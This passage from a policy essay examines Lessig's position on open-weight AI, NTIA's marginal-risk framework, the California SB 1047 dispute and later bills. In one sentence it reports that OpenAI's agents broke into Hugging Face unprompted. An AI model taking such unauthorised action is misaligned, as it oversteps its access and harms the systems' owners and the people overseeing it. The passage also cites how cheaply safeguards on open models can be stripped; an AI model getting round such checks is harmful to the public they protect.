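That advice came from NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which published its assessment of marginal risk the day after Lessig's column. In a fact sheet, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor the risks but not restrict the weights of systems then available. Lessig had told Transformer that existing models were unlikely to pose a significant risk, so he and the agency differed little about the models of 2024. They differed more about the burden of proof, since NTIA wanted significant evidence of danger before any restriction and Lessig wanted people to worry before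 any release.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) also describes how a government could set the threshold that Lessig left undefined. Officials would list specific risks, choose indicators for each, and decide in advance what level should prompt a response. In one example, the risk was that models would enable more people to make a weapon, and officials would track how much expertise and what materials a person still needed. They could respond by limiting the public to versions that a developer hosts, or by restricting the materials instead of the weights. NTIA would restrict weights only if the marginal risk substantially outweighed the marginal benefit.

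Choosing an indicator of potential danger is difficult. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, a model counted as potentially dangerous only if it had at least tens of billions of weights. NTIA noted that the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on a number of tests. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of weights. The amount of computing used in training has a similar weakness, because better methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount. NTIA thought such numbers could help officials pick out models to examine, but that officials should also measure what the models can do.

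NTIA admitted that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had built or released the dangerous model. It proposed watching closed models, which usually gain an ability before open models do, and called the time between the two the "policymaking runway".

Estimates of that time vary. Nobel and colleagues cite the research institute Epoch AI, which in October 2025 put the average lag at about three months. Alexander estimated six months and thought the lag had been stable for several years. 吕 (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, put the gap at 3.3 per cent in average performance after the Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi K3 that July. A percentage is harder to interpret, because a few points may represent months of progress on a test that the best models nearly pass.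 Even six months is shorter than the time between SB 1047's introduction in February 2024 and its veto in September.

Whether the models of 2026 have reached Lessig's threshold depends on the danger. For hacking, closed models probably have, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July without anyone telling them to. If open models lag by six months, they would reach the same level in early 2027. The evidence is weaker for biological weapons. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit to novices, but it tested only models from mid-2025.

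No government in the United States had adopted such a threshold when the letter appeared, and the debate in Washington was mainly about China. Masnick reported that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had threatened sanctions over distillation, which he called theft. A rule against stealing from American companies would not stop a Chinese developer from releasing a dangerous model it had trained without stealing.

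An American capability threshold would have a similar gap. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and NTIA warned that restrictions would depend heavily on agreement between countries. Lambert and Xu expected American limits to push the rest of the world towards China's models. If Meta withheld a dangerous model and Moonshot released an equally capable one a month later, the American rule would have delayed public access to that capability by only a month.

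## The fight over California's SB 1047

In August 2024 Lessig campaigned for SB 1047, Scott Wiener's bill to regulate the most expensive AI models. The bill covered both open-weight and closed models, and much of the dispute was about whether a company that gives its weights away could comply.

### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud-computing prices. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation.

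Before training, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, including harm from versions that others had modified, and when the developer would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish the protocol but could leave out trade secrets and details that would endanger the public.

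Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and take reasonable care to add safeguards. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, is the care a sensible person would take in the same situation. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so its definition used a version of marginal risk.

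From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer every year. Developers would have to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. They could not punish employees for telling the state about an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. This protection would close the gap Lessig had complained about during the "right to warn" campaign.

Wiener weakened the bill several times to win support. *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a Brookings commentary published two days before the veto, explained that an earlier version had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, probably a higher standard than reasonable care. Anthropic asked for the change the commentary considered most significant. The commentary said this change stopped the attorney general from suing until a critical harm had happened or was imminent.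 The final text does limit fines to violations that cause harm or pose an imminent threat. But it lists court orders separately, without that condition, so the attorney general may have kept more power than the commentary suggested.

### The four professors' letter

On 7 August Lessig and three computer scientists wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology". They pointed out that it required no licence and relied on companies to assess their own risks. It also didn't make companies strictly liable for a catastrophe, which would have required them to pay for the damage however careful they had been. They complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers faced more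 regulation than AI systems that could cause catastrophes.

The professors also argued that large developers had already promised to do much of what the bill required. This suggests that the bill would have added little to their obligations, but it could also make a law seem unnecessary. The professors answered that companies have "massive incentives" to break voluntary promises, and they strongly endorsed the bill's protections for whistleblowers.

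They did not mention open weights. Lessig separately told TIME in an email that California was the best place to take an early lead because so many of the top AI firms were there.

### Lessig's quarrel with members of Congress

Three weeks later, on 30 August, The Nation published Lessig's (2024) *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*. He dismissed the claim that the bill would end open-source AI as "malarkey" and blamed opposition to the bill on the power of money in politics. But he spent most of the article answering Democratic members of Congress.

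The first of them was Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley and was the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats wrote to Newsom asking him to veto the bill, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported. Lessig said he was quoting a letter to Wiener, but one phrase he quoted, "extreme misuse scenarios", is from the letter to Newsom and isn't in Lofgren's letter to Wiener.

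Lofgren's main objection about open models was that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its technology. She wrote that developers would respond by no longer releasing open models. Lessig answered "Wrong", saying that a developer would be liable for misuse only if it had also failed to take reasonable care. He was right about that, but Lofgren had a point too, because the duty of care extended to copies and modified versions. A developer that carelessly released a dangerous model could therefore have to pay for what a stranger did with it.

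She also warned that "kill switches" would ruin the businesses that grow up around AI models, since no entrepreneur would build on a system that its developer could turn off at any time. Lessig compared the requirement to circuit breakers in an electrical grid, which don't deter anyone from making electrical products, and added that it applied only to models the developer controlled. Wiener (2024), in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, had already told Lofgren that a developer would not have to shut down a model after open-sourcing it. The text she was criticising was less clear. Brookings explained that a June amendment had limited the duty for modified versions and copies to those "controlled by a developer", but had not applied that condition to "a covered model". The legislature fixed this in the final version.

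Lessig then weakened his own answer by arguing that a shutdown capability would make open models more attractive to businesses, because they could stop a runaway system before it caused harm and exposed them to a lawsuit. But the bill didn't require this capability in released copies, which is why it posed no threat to open models.

Lofgren also thought the bill focused on hypothetical risks and neglected proven ones such as discrimination and deepfakes. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had caused mass casualties. Lessig replied that nobody claimed they had, and that the bill was meant to prevent that. He wrote that rejecting it for ignoring other harms would be like rejecting a wildfire bill because it does nothing about floods. This is a good answer to the complaint about priorities, but it doesn't show how likely a catastrophe has to be before the state should act.

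He was less fair in asking when members of Congress had become experts in AI. In a letter of 19 August, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) pointed out that the science committee had held fifteen hearings since 2019 with AI risks as a major focus. As an alternative, they proposed controlling the physical tools and materials needed to make a biological or chemical weapon.

Two smaller disputes were about federal agencies. Lofgren wrote that the bill required companies to follow guidance that did not yet exist from NIST, the government's standards institute. The bill only told companies to "consider" such guidance, as Lessig said, and NIST had published a detailed draft in July. Lofgren also cited federal advice that the government should not restrict open weights "at this time". Lessig attributed this advice to NIST, but it came from NTIA, as Lofgren had written.

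### Objections from open-source developers and industry

Open-source developers shared Lofgren's worry about liability. Mozilla (2024) wrote to Wiener on 8 August with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that releases open models. They said the maker of a word processor can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note, and a developer can't control the users of an open model without invading their privacy. They also found "reasonable assurance" too vague. Wiener soon replaced it with a standard that courts have applied for centuries, so this complaint is much weaker against the final bill.

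The comparison with a word processor used to write a ransom note is also less persuasive than it looks, because a criminal can write the note by hand and the word processor adds almost nothing. The bill, by contrast, dealt with weapons and attacks that people might manage only with a model's help, and it exempted harm from information they could easily get elsewhere.

CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the state's chamber of commerce, reported that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li thought limits on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI. Li was concerned that universities rely on models that larger companies release, and that those companies might stop. Universities themselves would have had no duties under the bill unless they spent more than its thresholds on a model. The AI Alliance, an industry group, similarly expected start-ups to become more dependent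 on proprietary systems.

In late August NetChoice (2024), a trade association for internet companies, and seven other groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. They said its fundamental flaw was that it regulated the development of models instead of their misuse, and that the state should hold the "bad actors" responsible. Punishing the bad actor is a reasonable answer to fraud or harassment, but it is much less useful against someone who has killed thousands of people and may be dead, abroad or unable to pay. The groups also argued that developers would struggle to work out the "average market price" on which the bill's thresholds depended, because cloud providers negotiate prices with each large customer.

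### A worked example

Suppose a developer spends $120 million on computing power to train a model and then releases the weights. One firm fine-tunes the model for $2 million and another for $12 million. The bill counted computing operations as well as dollars. If 10²⁵ operations cost $3 million, the developer used 4 × 10²⁶ and the second firm used 4 × 10²⁵. Both exceed the operation and cost thresholds that apply to them.

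| Company | Status under the bill | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer ($120 million) | Developer of a covered model | Protocol, testing, reasonable care, audits and incident reports; must be able to shut down only the copies it controls |
| First firm ($2 million) | Not a developer | None under the bill, though ordinary negligence law applies |
| Second firm ($12 million) | Developer of a new covered model | The same duties as the original developer, for its own version |

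The bill would not require anyone to be able to shut down the first firm's version. If that firm removes the safeguards and someone uses the modified model in an attack, the attorney general would have to ask whether the original developer was careless to release a model that people could modify so cheaply.

The bill's wording leaves some doubt even about that. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a "covered model derivative" as any copy or modified version of a covered model. But the bill's definition includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the $2 million version. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it probably wouldn't have protected a careless developer, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modifications and counted harm that the original model had materially enabled.

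Gandhi wrote in *Setting the Record Straight*, on behalf of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, that the fine-tuner and not the original developer would be responsible for the safety of the $12 million version. That is mostly right, but the original developer's protocol still had to address the possibility that someone would use its model to create another dangerous covered model.

The answer also depends on the price of computing. If 10²⁵ operations cost $10 million, the second firm's money buys only 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is below the threshold, so the firm has no duties under the bill, and its version counts as a derivative for which the original developer must take reasonable care.

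### Whether the bill would have restricted open release

Lessig agreed with the advice that the government should not restrict access to open weights at that time. "True, it shouldn't, but nothing in SB1047 would," he wrote. He called the bill "a protocol bill" that would only require companies to adopt safety procedures.

This leaves out the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban covered both open and closed models but would have been harder on open ones. Brookings noted that people could strip the safeguards from the leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A developer might therefore be allowed to offer a dangerous model through a service with filters and monitoring, but not to publish its weights. Brookings concluded that the bill would burden open release to the extent that a jury would consider it careless.

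*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, was the strongest reply to Lessig's position, though it was not addressed to him. It argued that liability laws put open developers at a disadvantage because they can't monitor or withdraw what they have released. It said they would face "uncertain and indeterminate liability", and courts would judge them by customs that closed developers had largely set. SB 1047 gives this fear some support because it told courts to consider whether a developer's protocol was inferior to those of companies with comparably powerful models, and most of those companies had controls that an open developer lacks.

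Lessig answered that everyone else already owes this duty of reasonable care. Open-source licences usually say that the author isn't liable for damage, and he thought that might make sense for ordinary economic losses. But a licence between a developer and a user can't take away the rights of anyone else the software injures. He saw no good reason to exempt software developers from the duty when the harm could be catastrophic.

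Bryan Choi, a law professor, has made the fullest case for this view. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), he argued that people who expect open-source AI to be immune from liability are relying on a discredited theory that charities should not have to pay for the harm they do. His earlier article, *Tainted Source Code* (2025), compared free code with donated food and blood. Common-law courts gave no weight to the fact that tainted food was a gift. Legislatures later gave donors limited protection.

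These arguments show that open developers don't deserve an exemption, but not what they have to do to be careful. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defended negligence as the main rule for AI partly because it takes more account of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. A court could therefore count an open model's value to researchers and small firms in its developer's favour.

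Before release, an open developer can also fine-tune its own model to see what an attacker could get from it, leave dangerous material out of the training data, or give access to a small group first. If the model has no dangerous abilities, being unable to recall it would hardly matter. If the tests show that a modified version could help someone cause mass casualties, the careful choice is to keep the weights private. The difficult cases are in between, where a developer could not know in advance what a jury would call reasonable. A cautious company might then withhold a safe model, which is what Lofgren and Li feared.

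So the bill would have restricted some open releases, and given the warning in his Economist column, Lessig should have wanted it to. His statement in The Nation is compatible with the column if "at this time" refers to the models of 2024, which he considered unlikely to be very dangerous. A RAND researcher told TIME in June that no existing system would have met the bill's thresholds. Lessig could oppose restrictions on the 2024 models and support a law that would restrict more dangerous ones later. But it would have been more accurate for him to say that SB 1047 restricted nothing yet.

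### The veto and the bills that followed

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September without mentioning open weights. He objected mainly that it selected models by cost and size. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that it ignored whether people used a system in high-risk settings, and applied strict standards to large models even for basic functions.

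Newsom did not accept the argument that such risks were too hypothetical to regulate. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he thought the state might have to act alone. He wanted a law based more firmly on evidence.

In April 2025 Lessig, Bengio, Hinton, Russell and others supported another California bill, SB 813, in a letter published by Fathom (2025). Under this bill, the attorney general would accredit independent organisations to write safety standards, and developers that chose to follow them would get some protection from lawsuits. The letter did not mention open weights. Lessig had insisted a few months earlier that developers should not escape ordinary liability, but the two positions are consistent, because SB 813 would protect only companies that met a standard. Such standards could even help open developers, if they specified which tests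 to run before publishing weights.

Newsom signed a narrower successor to SB 1047, Wiener's SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, the law requires developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and a transparency report for each model they release. They have to explain whether and how they reduce these risks, but the law doesn't prescribe a standard. An open developer can comply with this much more easily than with SB 1047, because it can publish a report along with the weights and doesn't need to control what happens to them afterwards.

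Other proposals were stricter on open models. According to AI Frontiers, members of Congress repeatedly introduced bills that would allow open release only of licensed, low-risk models and make it a crime to upload or even download others. Legislators in several states, including New York and Massachusetts, tried to codify or extend developers' liability for other people's misuse of their models. The AI Frontiers commentary opposed both approaches. If necessary, though, it would have developers get an outside evaluation before release, share the findings with a government institute and document their decision. These steps resemble SB 1047's testing and audit rules, without the liability.
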